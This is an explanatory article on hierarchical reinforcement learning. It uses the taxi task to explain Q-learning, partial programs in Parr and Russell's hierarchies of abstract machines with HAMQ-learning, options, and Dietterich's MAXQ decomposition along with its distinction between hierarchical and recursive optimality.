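# Constraining reinforcement learning with partial programs and structured prior knowledge

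## What does it mean to give a learning agent part of its program?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a robot, or a piece of software that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the simplest version, the designer supplies only the reward, but designers usually know more about the task. Someone who builds a delivery robot knows that it has to collect a parcel before handing it over, even if she doesn't know which corridor is quickest at noon.

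A partial program is one way for a programmer to write down the part of a solution she knows. It is an ordinary agent program, except that she deliberately leaves some decisions for learning to settle. *A few synthesizers and their algorithms* (Bodik, 2011) gives the example of a computer opponent in a strategy game. The programmer writes a skeleton that trains a few peasants, sends them out for wood and gold, and moves them to building barracks once there is enough wood. Learning then fills in the details from a reward function. Bodik divides the work this way because learning alone could not find good play efficiently, and programmers needed months to write a decent player by hand.

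Several methods related to partial programs let a designer supply other kinds of knowledge. They all use the same small body of theory as partial programs, and one toy problem is enough to explain it.

### The taxi task

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$, explained below. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

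*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) uses a small MDP that has since become a stock example. A taxi drives on a 5×5 grid with a few internal walls. Four squares are named Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. At the start of each episode, the taxi is on a random square, and a passenger waits at one of the named squares and wants to go to one of the four. The destination may be the square where the passenger is waiting, in which case the taxi must still pick up and put down the passenger. The agent has six actions: North, South, East, West, Pickup and Putdown. Every action earns a reward of −1, a successful delivery earns an additional +20, and an illegal Pickup or Putdown earns −10. Driving into a wall earns the usual −1 and leaves the taxi where it was. The episode ends when the passenger is delivered.

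A state must include everything that affects what happens next. Here that means the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's position (one of the four named squares or inside the taxi, so 5) and the destination (4), which gives $25 \times 5 \times 4 = 500$ states.

Readers who try the task will probably use a slightly different version. The Farama Foundation's widely used implementation also has 500 states, but its episodes never start with the passenger already at the destination, so only 400 can occur while an episode is running. Its −1 reward also applies only when no other reward does, so the final Putdown earns 20 instead of Dietterich's 19, and the same route scores one point higher.

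### Policies, discounting and Q-values

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. Its value in a state is the total reward the agent can expect by starting there and following the policy. In one of Dietterich's examples, the taxi is one square south of Red, the passenger is waiting at Red, and the destination is Blue. Under an optimal policy, the taxi uses one action to drive to Red, one for Pickup, seven to drive to Blue and one for Putdown. The ten actions subtract 10 from the total reward and the delivery adds 20, so the state's value is 10.

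That sum treats a reward ten steps away as equal to a reward now. Many problems have no natural end, and then a plain sum can grow without limit, so the usual practice is to multiply a reward $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ below 1:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\{r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the 20 points for the delivery in the example shrink to $20 \times 0.9^9 \approx 7.75$, the penalties for the ten actions shrink to a total of about 6.51, and the state's value is about 1.24. The best route stays the same, but the distant reward now only slightly exceeds the penalties. Dietterich's taxi task does not discount rewards ($\gamma = 1$).

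To choose between actions, the agent needs a value for each action in a state, not just for the state itself. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In the undiscounted example, North has a Q-value of 10 because it is the first step of the best route. Driving into a wall has a Q-value of 9 because it loses a point and leaves the state unchanged. An illegal Putdown also leaves the state unchanged but loses 10 points, so its Q-value is 0. An agent that knew all the correct Q-values would need no further planning, because it could take the action with the largest Q-value in every state.

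Q-learning is a method for estimating these numbers without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards in advance. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and finds itself in $s'$, it adjusts a single entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad \text{where } y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

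The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence $y$, which is the reward just received plus the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from the next state. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the correct Q-values with probability 1.

The "infinitely often" requirement is the difficulty, as a small example shows. Suppose that every entry in the taxi's table starts at 0, that $\alpha = 0.25$, and that the agent makes its first delivery by chance. The episode ends with a reward of 19, and the entry for that Putdown rises from 0 to 4.75. Nothing else in the table changes. The entry for the last driving move doesn't benefit until the taxi next drives onto that destination square with a passenger who wants to go there. If that entry is still 0, it then rises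 to $0.25 \times (-1 + 4.75) \approx 0.94$. The effect of the reward spreads backwards along the route one step per visit, and shrinks with each step.

### What the unstructured learner has to find out

With 500 states and six actions, the table for the taxi task has 3,000 entries. That is tiny by computing standards but still a lot to fill in by trial and error, and much of the table encodes facts that no designer would think worth making the agent learn.

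A taxi cannot put down a passenger who is not in it. The passenger is outside the taxi in $25 \times 4 \times 4 = 400$ of the 500 states. The table has a separate Putdown entry for each of them, and the agent learns nothing about the other 399 from a penalty in one. Another 100 entries represent the fact that a taxi cannot pick up a passenger who is already aboard. So a sixth of the table represents the rule that pickup comes before delivery, which the designer could have stated in one line.

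Pickup works in only 16 of the 500 states, because the taxi must be on the passenger's square and there are four such squares and four destinations. Putdown earns the 20 points in only 4. At the start the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. If it chooses at random in a state where neither Pickup nor Putdown is legal, it loses an average of 4 points per step, compared with 1 for driving. It must happen on a legal Pickup and then a legal Putdown at the right square before it receives any positive reward. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1997), call this the "blind search" phase. They expect prior knowledge to reduce it and to leave the learner with fewer decisions to get right.

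Dietterich measured the effect on a harder version of the taxi task, in which a driving action veers to one side with probability 0.2 and the passenger sometimes changes destination just after setting off. Over 100 training trials, a learner with a hierarchy of subtasks (the MAXQ method) did better than plain Q-learning from the start, because it never attempted a Putdown before a Pickup. It reached the best policy that its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and plain Q-learning needed roughly twice as many to reach the same level. However, plain Q-learning kept improving and ended up ahead, since the MAXQ taxi was slow to react when the passenger chose a new destination. Most of MAXQ's speed came from letting each subtask ignore features of the state that did not matter to it. When Dietterich switched that off, MAXQ took longer to converge than plain Q-learning.

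In larger problems, a neural network usually replaces the table and can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, but the difficulty remains. *Reward-Guided Synthesis of Intelligent Agents with Control Structures* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes deep reinforcement learning, which uses such networks, as less effective at exploring long robot-control tasks with sparse rewards. The paper attributes this to the lack of built-in assumptions that would support logical deduction and generalisation.

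### Decisions that last more than one step

Suppose now that the designer writes the obvious program for the taxi: drive to the passenger, pick up, drive to the destination, put down. She leaves the driving open because she does not want to work out the routes around the walls. The agent chooses among four directions when the program reaches "drive" and has nothing to decide when it reaches "pick up", whereas before it had six actions to choose from at every step. A choice point is a combination of environment state and program state at which the program leaves the decision to the learner. The program state is included because the right direction from a given square may depend on whether the taxi is heading to the passenger or to the destination. A rule for deciding at every choice point is a completion, and it turns the partial program into a full policy. The designer decides how much to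 leave open. Parr and Russell point out that their language covers the whole range from no constraint to a fully specified solution.

One consequence is that decisions stop arriving at regular intervals. Between one choice point and the next the program may run for one step or for fifty, and the theory has to keep track of the time. The tool for this is the semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), an MDP whose actions may last several time steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) credit Bradtke and Duff, Mahadevan and colleagues, and Parr with pioneering its use for this purpose. If an action takes $N$ steps, the value of whatever comes afterwards has to shrink by $\gamma^N$ where an MDP would use $\gamma$. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the corresponding form of Q-learning, in which only the new evidence $y$ changes:

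$$y = r + \gamma^{N} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is all the reward that arrived while the action was running, discounted back to the moment it began.

For the taxi one square south of Red, treating "fetch the passenger" as a single action leaves the value unchanged. The action takes two steps, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ its discounted reward is $-1 - 0.9 = -1.9$. The delivery that follows takes eight steps and is worth about 3.87 when it starts. The value of fetching first is therefore $-1.9 + 0.9^2 \times 3.87 \approx 1.24$, the same as the step-by-step sum, but the agent makes one decision instead of two. Without discounting, $\gamma^N$ is always 1, so the update is the ordinary one applied to longer actions.

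### Where the designer's knowledge can go

A program that leaves some decisions open is only one place where a designer can put her knowledge, and the formalisms in this field differ mainly in where they put it.

- A partial program, such as a hierarchy of abstract machines (finite-state machines that can call one another), fixes the course of the work and marks the decisions that stay open, such as which way to turn on each square.
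- Options, task hierarchies and policy sketches name the subtasks available to the learner, such as "fetch the passenger", with anything from a complete recipe for each to no recipe at all.
- A reward machine holds the record of progress that fixes the reward, so that the same square can earn something different once the passenger is aboard.
- A programmatic policy puts the restriction on the language of the answer, because what the agent learns must itself be a program and not a table or a network.
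- A shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation of a stated safety rule, say by refusing to let the taxi enter a closed street, and leaves the rest of the behaviour to learning.

### Where the idea came from

Parr and Russell trace partial descriptions of behaviour back at least to Hsu (1991), who wanted a way to specify an agent's behaviour bit by bit. In *Synthesizing efficient agents from partial programs*, the agent uses logic rather than reinforcement learning to fill in what the program leaves unspecified. To execute an arbitrary partial program, it has to prove theorems as it runs, which can be computationally intractable. Hsu therefore developed an algorithm that compiles each program in a restricted class into an agent that remembers as little as possible of what it has perceived and can always decide within a bounded time.

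The layered controller came from robotics, where Brooks had popularised building robots from simple behaviours stacked in layers. Parr and Russell judged the "teleo-reactive" agents of Benson and Nilsson to be even closer to their own machine language. Both designs started from a complete specification of the agent, even if the agent could later modify itself.

The evidence that hierarchy helps came from classical planning, where the planner has an exact model of what each action does. A hierarchical task network planner uses a library of recipes for breaking large activities into smaller ones. Parr and Russell (1997) reported that such planners could produce plans of tens of thousands of steps, while planners without a hierarchy could produce plans of only tens of steps.

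The closest predecessor within reinforcement learning was Dayan and Hinton's feudal reinforcement learning, in which the designer specifies a structure of subgoals and a fixed value for achieving each. Parr and Russell worried that subgoals can require a great deal of outside knowledge, and that it is hard to say how much reaching one contributes to the overall task. Dietterich adds that the feudal algorithm does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. Parr and Russell instead kept the layered controller, replaced some of its hard-wired decisions with open choices, and proved that a form of Q-learning converges to the best way of making those choices.

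## How does a partial program shrink the learning problem?

Parr and Russell's smallest example of a partial program is the single instruction "repeatedly choose right or down". Suppose an agent can move in four directions in each of $n$ states. A deterministic policy picks one direction per state, so there are $4^n$ such policies. The instruction removes every policy that goes up or left in any state, which leaves $2^n$. With ten states, the number of policies drops from 1,048,576 to 1,024.

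This count overstates what a learner gains, because Q-learning doesn't try policies one by one. The instruction only cuts its table from $4n$ entries to $2n$. Programs that run for many steps without needing a decision shrink the problem more, but a designer needs more than a list of allowed directions to write them.

### Machines with open choices

Parr and Russell's language for this is the hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM). Each machine in the hierarchy has a finite set of machine states, of four types:

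- An action state executes an action in the environment.
- A call state starts another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state lists several possible next machine states and leaves the selection open.
- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to its caller.

After an action or a call, a transition rule gives the next machine state. The rule may involve chance and can depend on features of the environment, such as "there is a wall ahead". In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, Parr explains why he preferred such features to a list that gives an action for each state number. Renumbering the states completely changes the behaviour the list produces, whereas a machine that reacts to walls and doors can work in a building of any size.

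The taxi program from the previous section is easy to write in this language. A top machine calls a driving machine, executes Pickup, calls a second driving machine and executes Putdown. Each driving machine has one choice state with the four directions as options, an action state for each direction, and a stop state that it reaches once the taxi is on the target square.

The null HAM, as Parr calls it, is a loop around one choice state that offers every action, so it places no constraint on the learner. In *Life*, the slides of a 2013 conference talk, Russell writes the same program in a few lines of ALisp, a later language for partial programs. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, treats HAMs as an early case of using programs as high-level policies.

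### The three-level navigation machine

Parr and Russell's main example is a maze of intersections and obstacle-cluttered hallways, with about 3,600 states. The agent starts in the top left corner and receives a reward of 5 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.999. It can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips to one side.

The HAM for this maze has three levels. The top machine is little more than a choice state for picking one of the four directions, and it regains control at every intersection or corner. The second level has four machines, one for travelling along a hallway in each direction. When a hallway machine meets an obstacle, it enters a choice state with four strategies for getting past it. Two back away from the obstacle and two follow its wall. The third level carries out these strategies with single moves.

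The designer left the choice of strategy open because neither is always better. The wall-following machine is very simple, but an obstacle that curves inwards in the direction of travel will trap it. The backing-off machine can get round any obstacle in this maze but may waste time doing so. A designer who can write both manoeuvres may still not know which suits a particular obstacle.

The program also assumes two sensors. A short-range sonar detects obstacles on the four neighbouring squares, and a long-range one detects intersections and the ends of hallways. The HAM uses their readings to discard pointless choices. At the start, for example, it excludes the hallway machine for going up because there is a wall in that direction.

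### Combining the program with the task

The next step is to turn the program and the task into a single decision problem. Call the HAM $H$ and the MDP $M$. Parr and Russell define a joint process, written $H \circ M$, whose states are all pairs of an environment state and a machine state. Parr's thesis gives the rules for moving from one pair to the next:

| Type of machine state | What happens to the environment | What happens to the machine | Reward | Discount |
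|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | It changes as $M$ prescribes | The transition rule gives the next state | As in $M$ | $\gamma$ |
| Call | Nothing | The called machine starts | 0 | 1 |
| Choice | Nothing | The agent selects the next state | 0 | 1 |
| Stop | Nothing | Control returns to the caller, whose rule gives the next state | 0 | 1 |

Only action states take time in the environment. Everything else is bookkeeping, so it earns no reward and involves no discounting.

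The taxi's top machine has four machine states (two calls, Pickup and Putdown), and each of the two driving machines has six, for a total of 16. Pairing these with the 500 environment states gives 8,000 joint states, but many of them can never occur. For instance, the taxi never heads for the destination while the passenger is still waiting at the kerb.

In most of the remaining pairs, the agent has nothing to decide. For example, if the machine state is Pickup, the only possible move is Pickup. The agent makes decisions only at choice points, which are pairs whose machine state is a choice state. In the taxi problem, this happens when the passenger is waiting and the taxi is on one of the 24 squares other than the passenger's ($24 \times 4 \times 4 = 384$ cases), or when the passenger is aboard and the taxi is not yet at the destination ($24 \times 4 = 96$ cases). This reduces the 8,000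 joint states to 480 choice points.

Removing the pairs with only one possible move leaves an SMDP in which each choice lasts until the next choice point. Parr and Russell call this smaller process $\text{reduce}(H \circ M)$.

For the taxi, its table has $480 \times 4 = 1{,}920$ entries, compared with 3,000 for plain Q-learning. The number of policies falls far more, from $6^{500}$ to $4^{480}$, a factor of about $10^{100}$. The table shrinks by only about a third because the taxi program still leaves a decision to the learner on nearly every square. The maze program leaves decisions only at intersections, corners and obstacles, so there is much less to learn per state.

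### Why the best completion is the best permitted policy

Parr and Russell's central theorem holds for any MDP and any HAM. It states that the optimal policy for the reduced process corresponds to the optimal policy for $M$ among all those consistent with $H$. In other words, solving the small problem gives hierarchical optimality, which means being the best of all policies that the given structure permits. (Recursive optimality, which judges each subtask by its own standard, is a different criterion.)

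The proof first shows that $H \circ M$ is an MDP. A pair of environment state and machine state contains everything that affects what happens next, since $M$ gives the probabilities of the next environment state and $H$ gives the rules for the next machine state. Decisions in $H \circ M$ arise only at choice points, so each policy for it is equivalent to a completion of $H$, and vice versa. Running a completion in $M$ yields the same discounted reward as following the corresponding policy in $H \circ M$, because the bookkeeping moves don't affect the total. The best policy for $H \circ M$ is therefore the best completion of $H$ for $M$.

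Joint states that involve no choice can be removed without changing the best choice at any choice point. All policies behave the same way in those states, so a run of them acts like one long action, and the choice that started it determines the distribution of its reward, length and end point. Replacing the run with that long action leaves the value of every choice point unchanged.

Part of this result predates reinforcement learning with HAMs. In his slides, Russell credits the basic theorem, that choice states and extended actions form an SMDP, to Forestier and Varaiya (1978) as well as to his own work with Parr. According to Parr, the 1978 result showed how to combine finished pieces of policy optimally, but not where the pieces should come from. That was reasonable for factories, where people had already written control programs. With HAMs, the pieces can be incomplete.

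The theorem also means that the values in the reduced process are exact. If the start state has a value of 3 in that process, an agent that runs the completed program in the original task will earn 3 on average. Parr and Russell contrast this with state aggregation, which shrinks a problem by treating similar states as one. Aggregation can break the Markov property, which removes performance guarantees and may cause learning to oscillate or diverge.

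### Learning only at the choice points

Building the reduced process requires the transition probabilities of $M$, which a reinforcement learner usually doesn't have. Parr and Russell's HAMQ-learning avoids this construction by having the agent run the program in the environment and keep a table of Q-values for choice points only.

Between choice points it maintains two running totals, the accumulated reward $r_c$ and the accumulated discount $\gamma_c$, which start at 0 and 1. After each action with reward $r$, the agent updates them in this order:

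$$r_c \leftarrow r_c + \gamma_c\, r, \qquad \gamma_c \leftarrow \gamma\,\gamma_c$$

When the program reaches a new choice point $[t,n]$, with environment state $t$ and machine state $n$, the agent adjusts the entry for the choice $a$ that it made at the previous one, $[s_c,m_c]$:

$$Q([s_c,m_c],a) \leftarrow Q([s_c,m_c],a) + \alpha\,[\,r_c + \gamma_c V([t,n]) - Q([s_c,m_c],a)\,]$$

Here $V([t,n])$ is the largest Q-value at the new choice point. The agent then resets the totals to 0 and 1.

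Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the program takes three actions between two choice points, with rewards of −1, −1 and 5. The accumulated reward is $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 5 = 2.15$, and the accumulated discount is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If the new choice point has a value of 10, the target is $2.15 + 7.29 = 9.44$. With an old Q-value of 4 and a learning rate of 0.5, the new Q-value is $4 + 0.5 \times (9.44 - 4) = 6.72$. This single update carries information back three steps, whereas ordinary Q-learning carries it back one step at a time.

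Parr and Russell prove that for any finite MDP and any HAM, HAMQ-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal choice at every choice point. On average, the agent's updates use the same signal that it would receive if it acted directly in the reduced process, so the existing convergence proof for Q-learning carries over. The conditions carry over too. The agent must keep trying every choice, and its learning rates $\alpha_i$ must satisfy

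$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

The first condition keeps the updates large enough in total to correct any wrong starting value. The second makes them shrink fast enough for random variation to average out. A rate of $1/i$ at the $i$-th update satisfies both. The constant 0.5 in the example satisfies only the first, so an agent that used it throughout would not be guaranteed to converge to the correct values. The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes.

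### The maze experiment

Parr and Russell tested the navigation HAM in two ways. In the first, they gave the computer a full model of the maze and used policy iteration, a planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Solving the original maze took 4,544 seconds. Solving the reduced one took 185 seconds, plus 866 seconds to transform the model with code that they admitted was poorly optimised. The total of 1,051 seconds is still less than a quarter of the original time. However, the longer run found the optimal policy for the maze, while the shorter one found the best policy that the HAM permits, which Parr and Russell describe as "good".

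The second test measured learning without a model, with learning curves averaged over 10 runs. Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level that HAMQ-learning reached after 270,000, about 33 times as many. After 20,000,000 iterations, Q-learning was still doing worse than HAMQ-learning.

Parr attributes much of this to blind search. Once HAMQ-learning starts down a hallway, it keeps trying to reach the far end, so it covers large parts of the maze early on. The plain Q-learner can wander the top left corner for a long time before enough random moves take it towards the goal. It must also learn four values for every state, about 14,400 in total.

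Parr and Russell caution that the speedup "reflects the provision of knowledge in the form of the HAM". The HAM learner started with working routines for following hallways and getting around obstacles, and with a built-in interpretation of the sonar readings, while the Q-learner started with none of these. Parr and Russell also note that standard techniques for spreading rewards back faster would have improved the Q-learning results, though the same techniques would work with HAMQ-learning. The factor of 33 is therefore the speedup from one well-chosen program in one maze, and it doesn't predict how much another program would save.

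The comparison is easier to defend because the knowledge in the HAM was fairly generic. Parr points out that the same HAM could be used in any navigation task with similar sensors, which would spread the effort of writing it over many tasks. The experiment used only one maze, so it could not show how well such reuse works.

### Choices that follow one another without an action

A HAM can still make the agent learn things that follow from the program itself. In a deep hierarchy, one choice often leads straight to another, with no action in between. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (Bai and Russell, 2017) shows how to exploit these direct transitions.

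Bai and Russell's taxi program first chooses between fetching and delivering the passenger, then chooses a direction, and then chooses whether to drive one square or two. If the agent chooses "fetch" and the taxi is not already beside the passenger, it chooses a direction before anything in the world changes. The value of choosing "fetch" must therefore equal the value of the best direction, and the value of a direction must equal that of the better distance. Ordinary HAMQ-learning estimates all three separately. Bai and Russell's algorithm, HAMQ-INT, detects when no environment time has passed between two choice points and records the link. It then calculates the earlier value from the later ones, so the agent here only has to learn the values of the distances from experience.

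Averaged over 400 runs of the taxi task, HAMQ-INT clearly outperformed HAMQ-learning. The task somewhat favoured HAMQ-INT, because Bai and Russell included the choice of distance partly to create more of these links.

They also tried a much harder problem, a simulated football exercise in which three players keep the ball away from two opponents. They compared the HAM learners with a learner that selects among options, which are multi-step actions with a starting condition, an internal policy and a stopping condition. One of its options was a hand-written routine for moving into open space, while the HAM learners had to learn that movement. HAMQ-learning overtook the option learner after about 15 hours of training, and HAMQ-INT finished ahead of both. The convergence theorem does not cover these runs, because the football problem has continuous states and the learning rate stayed fixed at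 0.125.

### Restrictions on the program and on the guarantee

The original theorem requires the call graph, which shows which machines call which, to be a tree. The taxi program shows why. It drives twice, once before Pickup and once before Putdown. If both calls used the same driving machine, the machine state alone would not determine which action to execute when the taxi arrives. The next step would depend on history, and the joint process would not be Markov. The program therefore has two copies of the driving machine, one for each call. Copying machines can turn any hierarchy without loops into a tree, but the requirement still rules out machines that call themselves, directly or through others.

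Bai and Russell drop the tree requirement. Their joint state includes the whole run-time stack, which records which machines are active and where each will resume, so a single driving machine can serve both calls. But a program whose machines call themselves without limit can produce infinitely many stacks, and the table of Q-values then becomes infinite.

A more serious restriction is that the guarantee covers only policies the program permits. If the goal lies above and to the left of the agent, "repeatedly choose right or down" excludes every sensible route. HAMQ-learning will still converge to the best policy that remains. The learned values accurately measure how well that policy does, but not how much better an excluded one would have done. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that decomposition helps with long tasks only when it is meaningful.

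If the best permitted policy is not good enough, Parr suggests adding choice points or writing better machines. Failing that, the designer can go back to the original MDP and use the HAM's solution as a starting point. If the agent knows the value of every joint state, including those without a choice, it can look up the machine state with the highest value in each environment state and jump to it, even if the program would never have made that jump. Parr proves that the resulting policy, which depends only on the environment state, has a value at least as high as that of the best machine state available there. The policy may also break the HAM's constraints, so it can be better than anything the program allowed. This approach takes more memory, because the agent has to store values for all the joint states that the reduction had removed.

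## What is the best policy under a task hierarchy?

A HAM gives the learner a program with gaps. A designer can also supply complete routines and let the learner choose only when to use each one, or name the subtasks and let the learner work out how to do them. Naming subtasks takes less work, but it makes the best policy harder to define, because a policy can be optimal for every subtask and still perform poorly on the whole task.

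### Complete routines as actions

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option, or multi-step action, by three components:

- The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The internal policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action while the option runs.
- The termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability $\beta(s)$ that the option stops when it reaches state $s$.

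The initiation set saves the designer work. In one of their examples, a hand-written routine for docking a robot with its battery charger only has to cover states where the charger is in sight. For the taxi, an option "drive to Red" could start on any square except Red, follow the shortest route, and stop with probability 1 at Red and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary action counts as an option that always stops after one step.

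Any fixed set of options turns an MDP into an SMDP. With an option's policy and termination condition fixed, the starting state $s$ determines the probability $P(s',N|s,o)$ that option $o$ ends in state $s'$ after $N$ steps, as well as the expected reward along the way. These quantities are enough to define an SMDP, so the agent can learn the options' values with SMDP Q-learning. Sutton and colleagues also allow an option's decisions to depend on everything that has happened since it started, so an option can time out after, say, 20 steps.

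Options don't restrict the agent if it also keeps its ordinary actions. Suppose the taxi keeps its six actions and gains four options for driving to the named squares. It can still follow any earlier policy by ignoring the options. The best achievable value doesn't rise either, because an option only executes ordinary actions, and in an MDP no policy that depends on the history beats the best policy that depends only on the current state. The optimum is therefore the same as before, but the table of Q-values grows from 3,000 entries to as many as 5,000. Dietterich notes that it is hard to prove anything about how much such options speed up learning, and that they may even slow it down.

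If the four driving options replace the four driving actions, the taxi can no longer stop or turn between named squares. This does no harm in the basic taxi task, because every trip ends at a named square. In the harder version, the passenger sometimes changes destination just after setting off. The best response is to change course at once, which no combination of the options allows. The agent can still learn the best policy that the options permit, which is again the hierarchically optimal policy.

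### Subtasks without recipes

Writing a complete policy for every option can be difficult. In Dietterich's MAXQ method, the designer instead specifies each subtask's termination condition, the actions it may use (ordinary actions or other subtasks) and, optionally, a pseudo-reward. The agent then learns a policy for each subtask. The pseudo-reward is a number for each state in which the subtask can end, representing how desirable that ending is. It affects what the agent learns to do inside the subtask but does not count towards the real reward.

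The taxi task has four subtasks:

| Subtask | Ends when | May use |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The passenger is at the destination | Get, Put |
| Get | The passenger is in the taxi | Navigate to the passenger's square, Pickup |
| Put | The passenger is not in the taxi | Navigate to the destination, Putdown |
| Navigate($t$) | The taxi is on square $t$ | North, South, East, West |

The lists in the last column are unordered. The HAM for this task fixed the order of driving and picking up, but here the agent has to learn that Navigate comes before Pickup. It doesn't have to learn that Get comes before Put, because Put's termination condition already holds while the passenger is waiting. Get and Put share a single Navigate subtask, so what the agent learns about driving to Red to pick up one passenger also helps it deliver another there.

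### Splitting a value between parent and child

Suppose subtask $p$ calls action or subtask $a$ in state $s$. MAXQ splits the expected reward for finishing $p$ into two parts:

$$Q(p,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(p,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while $a$ runs. $C(p,s,a)$, the completion function, is the expected reward from the end of $a$ to the end of $p$, discounted back to the moment when $a$ began:

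$$C(p,s,a) = \sum_{s',N} P(s',N|s,a)\,\gamma^{N}\, Q(p,s',\pi_p(s'))$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the policy for $p$. If $a$ is an ordinary action, $V(a,s)$ is its expected immediate reward. If $a$ is a subtask, $V(a,s)$ is the Q-value of the choice its policy makes in $s$, and this Q-value splits in the same way. We can therefore expand the value of the whole task level by level until we reach a single ordinary action.

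Take the taxi one square south of Red, with the passenger at Red and Blue as the destination. Under the optimal policy, Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate(Red), and Navigate(Red) uses North. Without discounting, the value of the state is

$$\begin{aligned}V(\text{Root},s) ={}& V(\text{North},s) + C(\text{Navigate(Red)},s,\text{North})\\ &+ C(\text{Get},s,\text{Navigate(Red)}) + C(\text{Root},s,\text{Get})\\ ={}& -1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10\end{aligned}$$

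Driving north gives a reward of −1 and completes Navigate(Red), so the second term is 0. Get still requires a Pickup, which gives another −1. Root then requires seven driving moves and a Putdown, which together give 20 − 8 = 12. The total matches the step-by-step sum from the first section.

If the taxi drove south first, it would need two more moves to get back to Red. The first two terms would become −1 and −2, but the last two would stay at −1 and 12, because the taxi would still end up at Red. The agent can therefore improve its driving without relearning what a delivery is worth.

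The learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, stores the expected rewards of ordinary actions and the completion values of subtasks. When $a$ ends in $s'$ after $N$ steps, the basic update is

$$C(p,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(p,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^{N}\,V(p,s')$$

If the designer uses pseudo-rewards, the agent keeps a second table of completion values that includes them. It uses this table to choose actions inside the subtask, and the original table to calculate what the subtask is worth to its parent. Otherwise the pseudo-rewards would distort every value higher in the hierarchy. Dietterich stresses that all levels can learn at once, without the higher ones waiting for the lower ones to converge.

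### Three standards of optimality

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal, and loses one point per step. Exit A is 3 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. Exit B is 5 steps away, and the goal is only 2 steps beyond it. The designer gives the robot two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal", and either exit completes the first. A hatch would get the robot to the goal in 4 steps, but the designer left the action that opens it out of both subtasks.

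- Unrestricted optimality means being the best of all policies for the MDP. The robot uses the hatch and needs 4 steps.
- Hierarchical optimality, the standard that HAMQ-learning meets, rules out the hatch. The robot uses exit B and needs 7 steps.
- Recursive optimality means that each subtask is solved as well as possible by its own standard, given the solutions of the subtasks below it. The nearest exit is the best way to complete "leave the room", so the robot uses exit A and needs 13 steps.

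MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy, so more training would not lead the robot to exit B. The value of "leave the room" is −3 through A and −5 through B. The remaining value, −10 after A or −2 after B, is part of Root's completion function, which is not used to choose actions inside "leave the room". Root cannot correct the mistake because the robot is already at exit A when "leave the room" ends. HAMQ-learning would find exit B because it counts the reward after the exit.

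More than one policy can be recursively optimal. If both exits were 3 steps away, using either would be recursively optimal, although one route would take 13 steps and the other 5. In his convergence proof, Dietterich breaks such ties with a fixed order of preference among actions, which may not favour the exit that is better for the parent task.

In the 2000 journal version of his paper, Dietterich gives the example of someone who needs both milk and film. The best plan may be to buy the milk at a more distant shop that also sells film, even though a closer shop would be better for buying milk alone. He explains that earlier researchers had not noticed this problem because each of their subtasks could end in only one state. The taxi's subtasks avoid it in the same way. Get always ends with the passenger aboard on the square where he was waiting, so the quickest way to complete Get is also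 the best start to the delivery.

### Why MAXQ accepts the weaker standard

Suppose the room has 25 squares and the goal can be in any of ten places. The better exit depends on the goal, so a hierarchically optimal learner may need separate values for all 250 combinations of square and goal. A recursively optimal learner needs values for only the 25 squares, because the nearest exit doesn't depend on the goal. It can also reuse the same solution in any other task that involves leaving this room.

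Dietterich describes this as a direct trade-off. In general, a subtask can ignore its caller only if nothing that happens after the subtask affects decisions inside it, but the robot needs to know about those later events to choose exit B. He prefers subtasks that ignore their callers because they allow state abstraction, which means ignoring features of the state that do not matter to the decision.

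He gives five conditions under which this is safe:

- A subtask can ignore a feature that has no influence on its rewards, its termination condition or the features it does use. Navigate can ignore the passenger's position and destination.
- An ordinary action needs only one value for all states in which its expected reward is the same. Driving north costs 1 everywhere, so it needs one value instead of 500.
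- A parent's completion value can ignore a feature that has no effect on where the child subtask ends. Wherever the taxi starts, it is on the passenger's square when Get ends.
- If the end of a child subtask always completes its parent successfully, the completion value is 0 and needs no storage. Put has this effect on Root.
- A subtask needs no values for states in which it cannot run. Put cannot run while the passenger is waiting.

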